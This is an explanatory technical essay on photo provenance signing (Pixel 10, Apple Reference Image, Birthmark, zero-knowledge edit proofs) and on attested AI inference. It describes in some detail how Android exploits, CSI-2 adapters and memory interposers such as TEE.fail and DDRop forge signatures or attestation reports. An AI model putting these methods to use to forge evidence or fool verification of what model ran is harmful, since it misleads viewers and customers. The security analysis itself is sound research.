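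The chip can't distinguish a generated picture from a real one, because it receives only the picture's hash, and the hashes of both look equally random. Even if the chip received the whole picture, it would need independent evidence that the pixels came from the sensor. One way to provide that evidence is to sign the sensor's data before the operating system can access it.

The cryptography did not fail, because the phone's own chip signed every forgery. A signature scheme is usually considered secure if an attacker cannot produce a valid signature on a message the key has never signed, even after obtaining signatures on many other messages of the attacker's choice. The Pixel's scheme still meets that definition. For the viewer, the result is the same as if the attacker had stolen the key, though the attacker has to keep a compromised phone at hand.

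Earlier work on attestation proposed tying the signing key to the attested program so that no other program could use it. Google ties the key to the camera app, but relies on the operating system to enforce this. Once an attacker controls the operating system, a program other than the attested one can use the key.

Buchanan reports testing the software route on the Pixel 8a and 9a, but reports no test on a Pixel 10, whose hardware could contain another obstacle. But his argument applies to any phone that relies on its operating system to decide who may use the key, and by Lynch and Hanna's own account, the security of the Pixel 10's claims depends on the operating system.

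### Why attestation misses the takeover

Owners who want root access usually get it by unlocking the bootloader and installing a modified operating system. Attestation was designed with this in mind and handles it well. It does much worse when someone exploits a flaw in a phone that has already started normally:

| What Google's authority checks | After unlocking the bootloader | After an exploit on a running phone |
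|---|---|---|
| Is the bootloader locked? | No | Yes |
| Did the phone start the maker's own software? | No, it started a modified version | Yes |
| How recent are the patches? | The other answers already rule the phone out | As recent as when the phone started |
| Does the authority issue a certificate? | No | Yes |

Every answer in the right-hand column is true. The phone started with approved software, and the exploit later changed what was running in memory.

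This weakens the judgement by Young and colleagues that secure signing is "relatively tractable" on phones. They cited the Pixel's design as an example. Android can reliably recognise a phone whose owner unlocked it in the official way, but a forger would not do that.

Google's defence is patching. Once Google fixes a known flaw, the certificate authority can refuse any phone that has not installed the fix. This is sensible, and it shuts out people who rely on old exploits. Lynch and Hanna acknowledged a year before Buchanan's report that everything depends on current patches.

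But the condition did not hold in August 2026, when working exploits were public but the patch was not. Buchanan says new exploits now appear faster than Google can ship fixes, partly because of language models. He also points out that governments and phone-forensics companies keep private collections of exploits, which no patch requirement can exclude because Google does not know about the flaws. These governments and companies have some of the strongest reasons to forge evidence.

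Google could adopt a stricter patch rule and refuse certificates to any phone whose latest patch is more than a few weeks old. That would exclude many honest owners, including all those whose phones no longer receive updates.

Buchanan goes further and says the problem can't realistically be patched, because his hardware attack works whatever software is installed. His tests only partly support this. The attack worked on a cheap Samsung phone until a security update turned on an additional protection. He doubts that such defences will hold in practice, and his original method still worked on Pixels. But the Samsung result shows that a maker can sometimes block a hardware attack with software, or at least make the attacker start again.

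### What the date still proves

A timestamp might seem to limit the damage, because if the clock is correct, someone who forges a picture of the street protest a week later cannot date it to the day of the protest.

In October 2026, Buchanan's *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* showed that even this can fail. He made a signed picture of the winning EuroMillions numbers for 28 August, with a timestamp from hours before the draw. The picture was an obvious montage, and he had not tampered with the timestamping service. The service confirms only that a hash existed at a given time. C2PA lets a signer leave parts of a file out of the hash, so the timestamp doesn't show when the current contents of those parts were added.

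His example relied on a remote timestamping service, which is at least independent of the phone, whereas the Pixel 10's clock is inside the device the attacker holds. Buchanan had not evaluated the clock but was highly sceptical of it. Google isolates it from Android, so root access alone may not be enough to change the time, but nobody outside Google appears to have shown whether it is.

### Google's response and the casual forger

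Buchanan says he reported the problems to the companies concerned at least 90 days before publishing. Alongside the picture, he posted a video that YouTube labelled "captured with a camera". The label disappeared the same day. He assumed that Google had removed it by hand, and linked to another forged video instead. Removing one label doesn't prevent further forgeries, but it shows that a platform can overrule a valid signature when somebody points out a fake.

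Google meanwhile kept extending the system to more people. Google Messages displays credentials for video and audio as well as photographs, a feature Sood reported eight days after Buchanan's post.

Lynch and Hanna say Google is working with C2PA on future assurance levels that will "push protections even deeper into hardware". There are only two levels so far, so a certificate cannot yet show whether a phone protects the whole path from sensor to signature or only the signing key.

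The existing design stops many people. A reporter for Android Authority found that the Pixel's credentials were easy to remove but that basic attempts to fake them failed. Someone who wants to pass off a generated picture in a family chat is unlikely to compromise a phone first. Posting the picture without credentials would be easier, since most genuine pictures have none.

How much a signature is worth therefore depends on who might have forged the picture. By Bayes' rule,

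odds(genuine, given valid) = odds(genuine) × P(valid | genuine) / P(valid | forged)

Suppose a viewer starts with even odds that a photograph is genuine, and that every genuine photograph validates. If one forgery in a hundred can get valid credentials, seeing valid credentials raises the odds to 100 to 1. If public exploits raise that share to one in two, the odds are only 2 to 1. If the forger is an intelligence agency with a private exploit, P(valid | forged) is close to one, and a valid signature is almost no evidence that the photograph is genuine.

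These figures can also change suddenly. A public exploit reduces the skill a forger needs, and a forger who can pay someone else to sign pictures doesn't need to own a suitable phone. A newspaper may not notice that forgery has become easy since it set its rules.

### Revoking one picture at a time

Nikon could respond to its flaw by revoking every certificate it had issued, because each camera used the same certificate for many pictures. Google uses a separate certificate for each picture, which makes revocation more precise but much less useful, because revoking a certificate affects only one picture.

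If Google learns that one picture is forged, it can revoke that picture's certificate without affecting any other photograph, which helps honest owners. But Google cannot use the forged picture to find others from the same phone, because the design that stops anyone from linking a protester's photographs also stops anyone from linking a forger's. If a compromised phone signs 1,000 generated pictures, somebody has to discover and report each one separately.

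Google could revoke certificates in bulk only if it recorded the software version associated with each one. It could then revoke the certificates that vulnerable phones received after an exploit appeared, but doing so would also invalidate genuine photographs from those phones. For a private exploit or a hardware flaw, Google would not know which starting date to choose.

Online revocation checks are also worse for privacy here, because each query concerns exactly one photograph. A downloadable list would avoid this problem, but it would need a separate entry for each forged picture.

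Some anonymous signature schemes for similar systems let a device prove, without revealing anything else about itself, that it did not make a particular earlier signature. If Google's authority required such a proof for each known forgery, the compromised phone could not get new certificates, and honest owners would stay anonymous. Lynch and Hanna do not mention this approach. The proofs take longer as the list of forgeries grows, and a forger could switch to another phone, though that would cost money.

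### Personal devices and managed services

In their Microsoft study, Young and colleagues conclude that signing in a well-run data centre is much safer than signing on a personal device, mainly because the administrators of a cloud service want it to sign honestly, while the person in charge of a personal device may be the forger. Several layers of security also protect the cloud service's keys and the software that assembles the manifests.

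They expect signing on personal devices to produce some content with misleading provenance, and worry that this will damage the reputation of manifests signed in the cloud. They are blunter in their summary than in their discussion of phones, writing that high-confidence results "aren't feasible" when a conventional offline camera or recorder adds the provenance. They write that trustworthy capture needs secure enclaves, which are isolated processing areas built into the device's hardware.

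Young and colleagues also examine how C2PA manifests, watermarks and fingerprints could support each other. A watermark here is an invisible identifier in the pixels, and a fingerprint is a hash that stays similar when a picture changes slightly. For media generated and signed online, they list 60 possible combinations of results from the three methods. Only 20 give high confidence, and in all of them either the file contains a valid manifest that matches it, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches it.

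Buchanan's forged picture would pass as high confidence in the first sense, because the file and its assertions were unchanged since signing. Microsoft can confirm that the assertions are also accurate only when it has both generated and signed the content in its own cloud.

That advantage is hard to transfer to a camera. A cloud service can verify the origin of a picture it generates because the whole process runs on its own computers, but a photograph records a scene outside them. If the phone only uploads its photograph for signing, a compromised phone can upload a generated picture instead, and the service will sign it, however well its key is protected. The service could add checks that a phone cannot run, or limit how many pictures one account submits, but it would still depend on the phone for its information about the scene.

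Young and colleagues accept that some people have to sign on their own devices. A photographer in a dangerous place may have no connection, or good reason not to use one. They recommend certificates that reflect how secure the device really is, and validators that warn people when the security is low. Google could, for example, issue Level 1 certificates to phones with an unfixed hardware flaw, which would be more honest than still issuing Level 2. But few viewers would benefit yet, because there was no guidance on how to display the levels when the study appeared.

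### Making real pictures look generated

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make synthetic content look authentic or authentic content look synthetic.

Suppose an official wants to discredit a genuine photograph of police at the protest, and someone uses a generative editing tool to erase a speck of litter from it. The tool correctly records that AI altered the picture. If a website displays only a short label about AI, many people will conclude that the police were never there, even though no one forged a signature or put false information in the manifest. The study proposes showing a thumbnail of the original and marking the edited region, so viewers can see that only the litter changed.

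A similar trick works on software that tries to recognise AI images. The attacker generates a close imitation of the real photograph, gets a detector to identify the imitation correctly as synthetic, and uses the result to cast doubt on the original.

The study imagines the opposite reversal, in which an attacker removes the labels from a generated picture and signs it as a camera capture with a certificate stolen from a device. A good validator can reject the picture if the owner has noticed and reported the theft, but with Buchanan's method there is no theft to report. The study acknowledges that even a careful validator may display false information when the signer is on the list of approved products, and the Pixel's camera app is on that list.

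Publicity about such forgeries helps people who want to dismiss real photographs. The official could claim that the picture of the police came from a compromised phone. The photographer could hand over the phone for examination, but a clean phone would not disprove this, because an exploit that changes only the running system may leave no trace after a restart.

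## Signing at the sensor: Apple Reference Image

Buchanan's forgeries were possible because an Android phone's operating system handles a picture before anything signs it. Apple's iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September 2026, has an optional mode called Apple Reference Image, in which the image sensor signs its readings before the operating system receives them. This also keeps generative processing out of the signed record, because the sensor signs before any software enhances the picture.

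### Fake data on the camera's wiring

An attacker may not need to control the operating system. In most phones and cameras, the sensor sends its readings to the processor over a standard connection called CSI-2, without encryption or proof of their origin. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) notes that shops openly sell adapters that convert a computer's HDMI video output into this format. An attacker could play a generated video on a laptop, feed it through an adapter into a phone's motherboard, and let the phone's unmodified software sign it. In the toy camera, this replaces the readings s with a forgery s′ and leaves the program f unchanged, so attestation passes. Jang does not report carrying out the attack, and fitting an adapter inside a slim phone would take some skill.

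In Jang's proposed design, the sensor and the processor first authenticate each other cryptographically. The sensor then encrypts each frame and adds a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with a shared secret key can compute. A counter stops an attacker from replaying an old frame. A trusted execution environment in the processor checks the tag, develops the picture and signs a C2PA manifest. The MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind CSI-2, released a similar protection for car cameras in 2024, but it protects the data only as far as the processor. Only the chip that holds the other copy of the shared key can check the tag, so everyone outside the phone still has to trust that chip.

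Jang's prototype covered only the tags; the trusted execution environment and the C2PA manifest were still only planned. It connected a Sony sensor to a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, through a programmable chip that needed about ten million clock cycles for each frame of 1920 by 1232 pixels. Video at 30 frames a second would need 300 million cycles a second, more than the design could manage on that chip. Jang concludes that the scheme needs dedicated cryptographic circuits. That seems right for video, but still photographs are much less demanding. At about four cycles per pixel, a 12-megapixel picture would need about 50 million cycles, or half a second at 100 MHz.

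### From the sensor to a signed negative

In Apple's system (Apple, 2026), the phone makes a signed record of the sensor's readings, which the company calls a secure digital negative, and Apple's servers later develop it into a viewable picture, the reference image. The system uses both steps because people can't view the raw readings, and signing only the finished picture would allow the attacks on the wiring and the operating system.

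Each sensor generates its own private key when it first starts up on the production line and never releases it, according to Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch. Apple certifies the matching public key. *«Apple Reference Image»* (Rechsteiner, 2026) explains that the factory also records which sensor and which Secure Enclave, the iPhone's isolated security processor, belong to the same phone. Because each sensor has its own key, someone who extracted one could imitate only that sensor. By contrast, Jang recalls that the security firm ElcomSoft compromised Canon's and Nikon's entire authentication systems in 2010 and 2011 by extracting signing keys from their cameras' firmware.

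When the owner chooses Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state that prevents even its own firmware from changing the pixel data. The sensor signs the data immediately after capture. An adapter on the wiring or an exploit in iOS can still destroy or withhold the data, but changing it invalidates the signature.

A few values, such as the focal length and the boundaries of any digital zoom, come from outside the sensor. The Secure Enclave signs these, and Apple notes that they cannot alter the pixel values. They can still affect what a viewer sees. If compromised software supplied a false zoom boundary, a genuine photograph of a protest could be cropped to leave out the police line that the protesters were facing.

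The phone stores the negative beside the ordinary photograph, which the owner can edit as usual. The owner can leave the negative undeveloped indefinitely.

### Two timestamps

Apple's design does not rely on the phone's clock. While the phone is online, it regularly collects a signed timestamp, or token, from Apple's servers, on average every 15 minutes, and keeps the latest one. When someone takes a reference photograph, the sensor signs this token together with the pixels. The phone then requests a second timestamp for the result. A photograph of the street protest taken at 14:09 could end up with any of these records:

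| Situation | Latest token | Second timestamp | What a viewer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone is online | 14:00 | 14:10 | Taken between 14:00 and 14:10 |
| The network fails at 14:01 and returns at 18:30 | 14:00 | 18:30 | Taken between 14:00 and 18:30 |
| The servers cannot verify the token | None usable | 14:10 | Taken between 31 March 2026 and 14:10 that day |

Apple uses 31 March 2026 in the last case because, as Rechsteiner reports, the feature did not exist before then.

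Nobody can know the content of a token before Apple issues it, so a signature that covers the token must be later than the token. The second timestamp covers data that must already exist. A person who controls the phone can use an old token or delay the second request, but either trick only widens the window. Someone who forged a picture a week after the protest might get a window that included the day of the protest, but it would be at least a week wide. An editor should therefore check the window's width as well as its dates. Honest photographers will also have wide windows if the authorities shut down the mobile network during a protest. The method also depends on Apple running its timestamp service honestly.

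### Developing the negative

In *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max*, a blog post from the day of the announcement, Tsai (2026) wondered why the photograph had to go to a server. The server is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple built to run AI requests too large for a phone and designed to keep even Apple staff from seeing the data.

The servers check the signatures of the sensor and the Secure Enclave and confirm that both parts belong to the same phone. They then do the processing that the sensor skipped: demosaicing, tone mapping and compression to a JPEG. Apple's signing service signs the JPEG with two algorithms, RSA-3072 and ML-DSA-87, according to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026). ML-DSA-87 is designed to resist quantum computers, and a forger would have to break both algorithms.

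The answer to Tsai's question is that the phone may belong to the forger. Jang proposes developing pictures in a protected part of the phone's processor. This avoids uploading them, but it leaves the crucial software in a device that an attacker can take apart. For this reason, Young and colleagues preferred signing in the cloud. Unlike an ordinary cloud service, Apple's servers can also reject a generated picture that a compromised phone uploads, because the phone's operating system cannot produce the sensor's signature.

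Before signing, the servers also run a neural network that scores whether the readings have the physical characteristics of Apple's sensors, as a backup in case someone extracts a sensor's key. Gregory says Apple keeps the workings of this check private, which he finds defensible because publishing them would help forgers. The network does not change any pixels, so a mistake cannot add invented detail to a picture, but it could still hurt honest photographers. If the network wrongly flagged one genuine picture in 100,000, an illustrative rate, ten million reference images would include 100 false alarms. Apple also keeps a running score for each sensor and can revoke all of that sensor's pictures if its readings drift too far from what Apple expects. A photographer with a damaged sensor would have no way to examine that judgement.

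### Where the trust has moved

In the notation of the toy camera, the sensor signs s, Apple's servers run f, and Apple signs y = f(s). Compared with the Pixel 10, the viewer relies on different parties at nearly every step:

| What the viewer needs | Pixel 10 relies on | A reference image relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The readings came from the sensor | Android and Google's camera app | The sensor's hardware, and the factory that certified its key |
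| Processing invented nothing | Google's camera app | Apple's development software, which outsiders can inspect |
| The time is right | An isolated clock in the phone | Apple's timestamp service |
| No other program can get a signature | Android, which controls access to the key | Apple's signing service |
| Someone will withdraw forgeries | Google, one picture at a time | Apple, one picture or one sensor at a time |

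The phone's operating system, which Buchanan took over, no longer appears in the right-hand column, and Apple appears in most of the rows. One commenter on Schneier (2026), *Apple's Verified Photography System*, described the arrangement as Apple vouching for an image after its owner uploads it to Apple.

The signing service deserves the most attention. Gregory says the same Apple signature appears on every reference image, so viewers never see the sensor's signature. Anyone able to use Apple's signing key, whether a thief, an employee or a government with a court order, could sign a generated picture. Apple's signing infrastructure is much harder to attack than a phone, but a successful attack would cast doubt on every reference image, whereas Buchanan's method compromises one phone at a time.

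### How far outsiders can check the development

Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple's assurance that experts "can examine the software that does the work". This builds on promises Apple made for Private Cloud Compute in 2024, which ComputerBase reproduces. Apple said it would publish the measurement of all code running on the servers in a transparency log, a public record in which anyone can detect later alterations. It would also publish the software itself so that researchers could compare it with the log. If Apple kept its promise, a special program for one journalist's negative would appear in the log.

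Most of the published software consists of executables, with source code for only some components. Examining executables avoids the compiler trick that Thompson described, but it takes far more work than reading source code. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that researchers can run the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple says the software behaves identically there except for changes to the boot process and the kernel.

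In principle, an expert could run the logged software on a negative and compare the result with the signed JPEG. The expert could also compare the JPEG with the output of a plain, independent program. Both tests need the negative, which only the photographer has. After development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the owner restores it. A photographer who expects a dispute should restore it, but many won't know to do so until someone challenges the picture.

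Even an exact match would show only that the logged software produces this picture from this negative, not that Apple's signing service rejects pictures made in any other way, because decisions about what to sign are made on Apple's side, where the viewer can't observe them. Auditors have examined Apple's controls over the system that prepares Private Cloud Compute servers for use (Apple, 2026), but their examination concerned the servers in general and covered May 2025 to April 2026, before the iPhone 18 Pro went on sale.

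No outsider appears to have published a reproduction or forgery of a reference image since the launch. This is weak evidence in Apple's favour, because the feature is only a few months old and works on just two expensive phones. Adam Horshack took a week to find the flaw in Nikon's camera, but he was using an ordinary feature. Apple's mode has few features to misuse, since it does not blend exposures or accept files from elsewhere.

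### Revoking one photograph or a whole sensor

Each reference image has its own unique identifier, or GUID. According to Apple's paper, as Schneier quotes it, Apple's revocation service "must maintain a private record of photo GUIDs and associated sensors". If Apple finds a single forgery, it can revoke that image's identifier. If it finds that someone has extracted a sensor's key, it can use this record to find and revoke every picture from that sensor.

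Apple can do this for a compromised device because it keeps a record that Google chose not to keep. Without that record, nobody can link a compromised Pixel's pictures to one another, so Google cannot do the same.

Apple's devices download the list of revoked pictures and check it locally, so nobody else learns which picture a viewer is examining. C2PA's online checks had the privacy problem of revealing this. A device that has been offline will have an old list, which delays notice of a revocation by days or weeks, whereas verifiers of the Nikon forgeries missed the revocation completely.

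Apple also promises that revoking a sensor will not reveal which pictures came from it. But if Apple added forty identifiers to the list on a day with few other additions, anyone comparing the old list with the new one could guess that they came from the same phone. Apple would have to delay some entries or mix in others to prevent this.

Another commenter on Schneier's post raised a more serious worry. Someone who wanted to suppress a journalist's photographs could deliberately compromise the journalist's phone and report it, so that Apple would revoke all the photographs taken with it. An ordinary exploit would not justify this, because it does not expose the sensor's key. Extracting the key would require having the phone in hand, and even then Apple could revoke photographs individually and keep those whose second timestamp is earlier than the phone's seizure. Whether it did so would depend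 on its policy, and photographers would need to know how to appeal.

### What Apple can find out about a photographer

Apple argues that systems based on C2PA put photographers at risk by tying pictures to a public identity. This is a fair criticism of Nikon's service, which required owners to register, but not of the Pixel 10, which uses a new key for each picture and involves no user account.

Reference images protect photographers' privacy well against the public. Because Apple signs them all in the same way, nothing obvious links two pictures from the same phone. Schneier writes that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone, but a commenter pointed out that Apple promises the opposite in its paper. Rechsteiner adds that timestamp requests pass through a relay that hides the phone's IP address from the timestamp service.

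The protection is weaker against Apple itself, or anyone who can compel Apple to answer questions. The company cannot see the pictures, but the revocation record connects each identifier to a sensor, and the factory record connects the sensor to a phone. Before the launch, 9to5Mac wrote, based on code in test versions of iOS 27, that Apple would see some sensor information and metadata but not the photograph itself. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27*, also based on that code, added that Apple would receive a hash of the picture. A government holding a published photograph of police violence could in principle demand that Apple trace the photograph's identifier to a phone, and then look for the buyer. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers similarly objected that the anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

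Apple also needs the record to revoke a whole sensor, so it could not simply delete the record. Apple could delete entries after some years, but it could then no longer revoke old pictures in bulk.

The negative is riskier to share than the finished picture. Apple's support page, as quoted by a commenter on Schneier's post, warns that a photo shared before development may include the device's serial number and the full frame, even if the photographer zoomed in. A source who sends a newspaper the negative as stronger proof could therefore reveal which phone took the photo, and perhaps the face of someone at the edge of the frame.

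### One company's system

Reference mode works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, not with the telephoto lens a photographer would want for a distant placard. The owner has to enable the feature in the settings and select it before taking the picture, so it cannot help with an ordinary photograph that later turns out to be important.

iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) reports that Apple restricted the feature in China and the EU at launch. MacTechNews' *Echtheitsbeweis bei Fotos* cites a notice in Apple's presentation that the feature is not available there, and adds that Apple gave no reason.

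Viewing a reference image requires an Apple device with the 2026 operating systems, though Gregory says Apple promises to support third-party viewers in the future. Gregory, who has campaigned for such camera modes for more than a decade and has worked on C2PA's guiding principles, calls Apple's capture method the most reliable yet. He particularly values that it does not need the photographer's identity or location. But he notes that Apple's paper does not specify whether the fraud check looks for photographs of screens, which other authenticated camera apps have tried to detect for years.

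Several people have asked why Apple did not use C2PA, whose manifests many programs can already read. Signing in the sensor does not rule out C2PA, and Jang's design produces a C2PA manifest. Apple's method of revocation would be harder to fit in, because C2PA's specification forbids downloadable lists of revoked certificates. That is a poor rule, and Apple's design is a good reason to change it. In the meantime, a photo editor could list a reference image as an ingredient in the manifest of an edited version. Someone could then follow the link and compare the two images, but a C2PA validator could not check Apple's signature.

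### Birthmark: records kept by press organisations

Ryan (2026), in *The Birthmark Standard*, objects to companies controlling verification at all, since their commercial interests may conflict with the public's. Ryan proposes a shared database, a blockchain, run by press-freedom groups, fact-checking networks and similar organisations. Gregory's organisation, WITNESS, is among the examples. Companies and agencies that publish pictures would not run it, because they have a stake in the answers. The design works as follows:

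1. The camera computes a hash of the picture and puts it in a short record.
2. It adds an encrypted token derived from its sensor's calibration map, a table made at the factory to correct for differences between the cells. More than 1,000 cameras share each table of encryption keys, so the servers that relay the token cannot identify the camera.
3. The maker decrypts the token and confirms that it belongs to one of its cameras.
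4. Once two independent servers have submitted matching approvals, the organisations add the record to the blockchain.
5. Anyone can later hash a picture and look it up.

A picture can therefore lose its metadata on social media and still have a record. Ryan also wants records to survive compression and cropping, but the lookup uses an exact hash, which changes when the pixels do. A compressed or cropped copy won't match the record unless somebody registers the new version too.

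The camera uses the calibration map as a secret that identifies it, not to test each picture against its sensor, so the proposal is less like Apple's than the map suggests. An attacker who could make a genuine camera issue a token might therefore register a generated picture. For processed pictures, the camera also reports which operations it applied and a "deviation score" for how far they moved the picture from the original. This score is an attempt to measure the processing gap, d(y, s), but it has the difficulty described earlier for any single number, since changing one digit on a number plate barely affects it. The camera also reports its own score, subject to random audits.

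Ryan reports a formal proof that the maker cannot link pictures to cameras, because it never receives a picture's hash. But the maker receives and signs a hash of the record, and the record becomes public. A maker that kept the requests it received could apparently hash the public records, find the match and learn which camera took the picture. Hashing the record together with a secret random value would prevent this.

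A prototype built with a Raspberry Pi 4 and a camera sensor demonstrates the cryptographic steps. The extra work in the camera is projected to take less than 100 milliseconds, and verifying a picture less than 500.

### Proving the edits instead

Apple's signature on a reference image covers exactly one version. If a newspaper crops it or blurs a bystander's face, the signature no longer applies, and publishing the original would expose the bystander. A zero-knowledge proof can solve this. Let y be the signed original, σ its signature, e the edit and y′ the published picture. The newspaper proves that it knows some y and σ for which

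Verify(pk, y, σ) = true and y′ = e(y)

where pk is the signer's public key. Readers see y′, e and pk, and learn that nobody made any other change, but they never see y.

To make the proof, a computer translates both conditions into a huge system of equations and shows that it has a solution. Checking the signature takes most of the work because it involves hashing the entire original. SHA-256 takes roughly 25,000 equations for each 64-byte block, so a 90 MB picture would need about 35 billion, not counting those for the edits.

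Naveh and Tromer showed with PhotoProof (2016) that the idea works for any chosen set of permitted edits, and that one editor can pass a proof on to the next. Their prototype took about five minutes for a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. ZK-IMG, by Kang and colleagues (2022), could handle HD pictures on ordinary hardware. VerITAS, by Datta, Chen and Boneh (2024), handled 30 megapixels by replacing the usual hash with methods that need far fewer equations. A proof took just over thirteen minutes and cost about $0.54 in rented computing with a weak signer such as a camera, and took just over three minutes with a more powerful one. Verification took less than a second in both cases. Two later systems are designed for personal computers. VIMz processes HD and 4K pictures piece by piece to save memory, and *Trust Nobody* is designed for high-resolution pictures on a laptop.

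Ryan rejects zero-knowledge proofs as too demanding for a battery-powered camera that has to respond in milliseconds, but the camera only has to sign. A newspaper can make the proof hours later on its own computers, and a thirteen-minute wait for it is tolerable for a front-page photograph.

The same mathematics could in principle replace Apple's servers. The sensor would sign s, and anyone with the negative could prove that y = f(s) for a published f. The proof could also show, without identifying the sensor's key, that Apple had certified it. Viewers would then have to trust the sensor and the factory, but not Apple's signing service. Apple would lose its simple way of revoking a whole sensor, and the sensor would probably need a different hash to make the proofs practical to compute. Demosaicing and tone mapping also involve many more steps than a crop.

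A proof establishes only that someone applied the edit e, and people still have to decide which edits to permit. If a newspaper permitted edits by a generative sharpening model, readers could verify that the model had redrawn the slogan on a placard without knowing what the original slogan was.

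## Attested AI computation on hardware the operator controls

A camera's signature should exclude generated content. When a company sells answers from an AI model, all of the content is generated, and the customer wants to know what generated it. The claim to verify is "this output came from this model on this input", or in symbols

y = F(W, x, r)

Here W is the model's weights, x is the input (including any hidden instructions the provider adds), and r is the random numbers used to choose among likely next words.

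Customers have reason to want proof of what a provider ran. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for a provider to save money unnoticed, such as switching to a smaller model, rounding the weights to fewer bits (quantization), or reusing an answer to a similar question. Providers also make honest mistakes, and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone there detected it.

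### What the processor measures and signs

Attested inference runs the model in a trusted execution environment on a server. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and keeps out the hypervisor and the people who administer it. Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protection to GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. A typical session works like this:

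1. The operator starts a virtual machine, and the processor hashes its initial contents. This hash is the launch measurement.
2. Software in the virtual machine asks the GPU for a signed report on the GPU's own firmware and settings, and checks it.
3. The virtual machine loads the model and creates a key pair for communicating with customers.
4. It asks the processor for a report. The report contains the launch measurement, the version of the processor's security firmware, whether debugging is on, and 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill as it likes. It uses them for a hash of its public key and a fresh random number from the customer.
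5. The processor signs the report with an attestation key that its maker has certified.
6. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurement with a published value, and accepts answers that arrive under the virtual machine's key.

The attestation report has no field for a model, a prompt or an answer. The weights usually load after launch, so the measurement covers them only if the measured software checks their hash. The same software determines what gets signed as an answer. The customer therefore needs someone independent to have examined that software, as with a camera app. Apple allows such examination for its Private Cloud Compute servers.

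The attestation report also does not show which machine the customer is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on diversion attacks, in which a customer verifies a legitimate server but encrypts data to a malicious one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented these attacks. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

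### The operator owns the machine

Confidential computing suits a customer who rents a server and doesn't want the owner to read the data. With attested inference, the AI company that supplies the report is the party whose honesty is in doubt, and it may also own the server, which would let it open the server's case at any time.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *TEE.fail* that the makers of these processors rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, but many applications use the processors to avoid having to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine anywhere, as long as it presents a valid attestation.

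In the autumn of 2025, two teams published three attacks that exploit this gap. Each attack uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot and can observe or redirect the traffic. The processor encrypts this traffic, but Intel weakened the encryption when it raised the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to as much as 1 TB. The same data written to the same place now always looks the same in encrypted form, which gives an observer something to work with. The processor also can't tell current data from an old copy. Researchers published two more attacks in September 2026:

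| Attack | Equipment | Affected systems | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Readable SGX memory and a break of SEV-SNP's attestation |
| WireTap (2025) | Second-hand electronics | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in an AMD virtual machine |
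| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | Intel TDX and SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On TDX, readable memory and false launch measurements |
| Mior (2026) | None, software only | AMD SEV-SNP | Readable memory and forged attestation reports |

SGX, Intel's older technology, protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, one of the universities that developed it. WireTap extracted a key in less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. For TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues used tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated laboratory equipment, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but an operator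 already has that control.

### What an extracted key allows

Anyone who holds an extracted attestation key can produce valid reports for computation that never ran in protected hardware. Suppose a provider sells answers from a large model and extracts the key from one of its own processors. It can then run a small model on an ordinary server and sign a report containing the approved launch measurement and a public key of its choice, and all of the customer's checks will pass.

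Extracting the attestation key is worse than Buchanan's attack on Android phones, because a copied key works on any computer. In Buchanan's attack, the key stayed in the chip, so the forger had to keep a compromised phone at hand. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date, and used it to sign arbitrary reports for both SGX and TDX. Intel can revoke a key once it learns of the theft, but a provider that has extracted its own key has no reason to report it.

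The GPU's separate report did not help. Chuang and colleagues ran GPU work with no protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation by using a report from a GPU in a different computer. They did not need to extract a key from the GPU. The customer relies on the virtual machine to confirm that the GPU belongs to that machine, so if the processor's report is false, a genuine GPU report is little evidence that the work ran on a protected GPU.

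The makers do not regard this as a failure of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and lists several generations of its Xeon server processors as affected, up to Xeon 6. AMD takes the same view. Nvidia's white paper on its H100 GPU excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks", according to the consultancy noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. This position is reasonable for a customer who rents from a large cloud company and trusts its physical security. But when the operator is the suspect, attested inference needs protection against physical attacks, which the makers never promised.

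### What changed in 2026

The attacks became cheaper and harder to detect. Earlier devices for DDR5 memory had to slow the memory down, which could reveal them. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built one that runs at full speed. It takes a few minutes to install, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

DDRop makes the memory module discard some of the data that the processor writes to it, without the processor detecting the loss. On TDX, an operator can use this to start a virtual machine with any software, then overwrite its launch measurement with that of an approved one. The processor then signs the false measurement, so the operator doesn't need to extract a key. Intel's stronger memory protection mode does not prevent this forgery.

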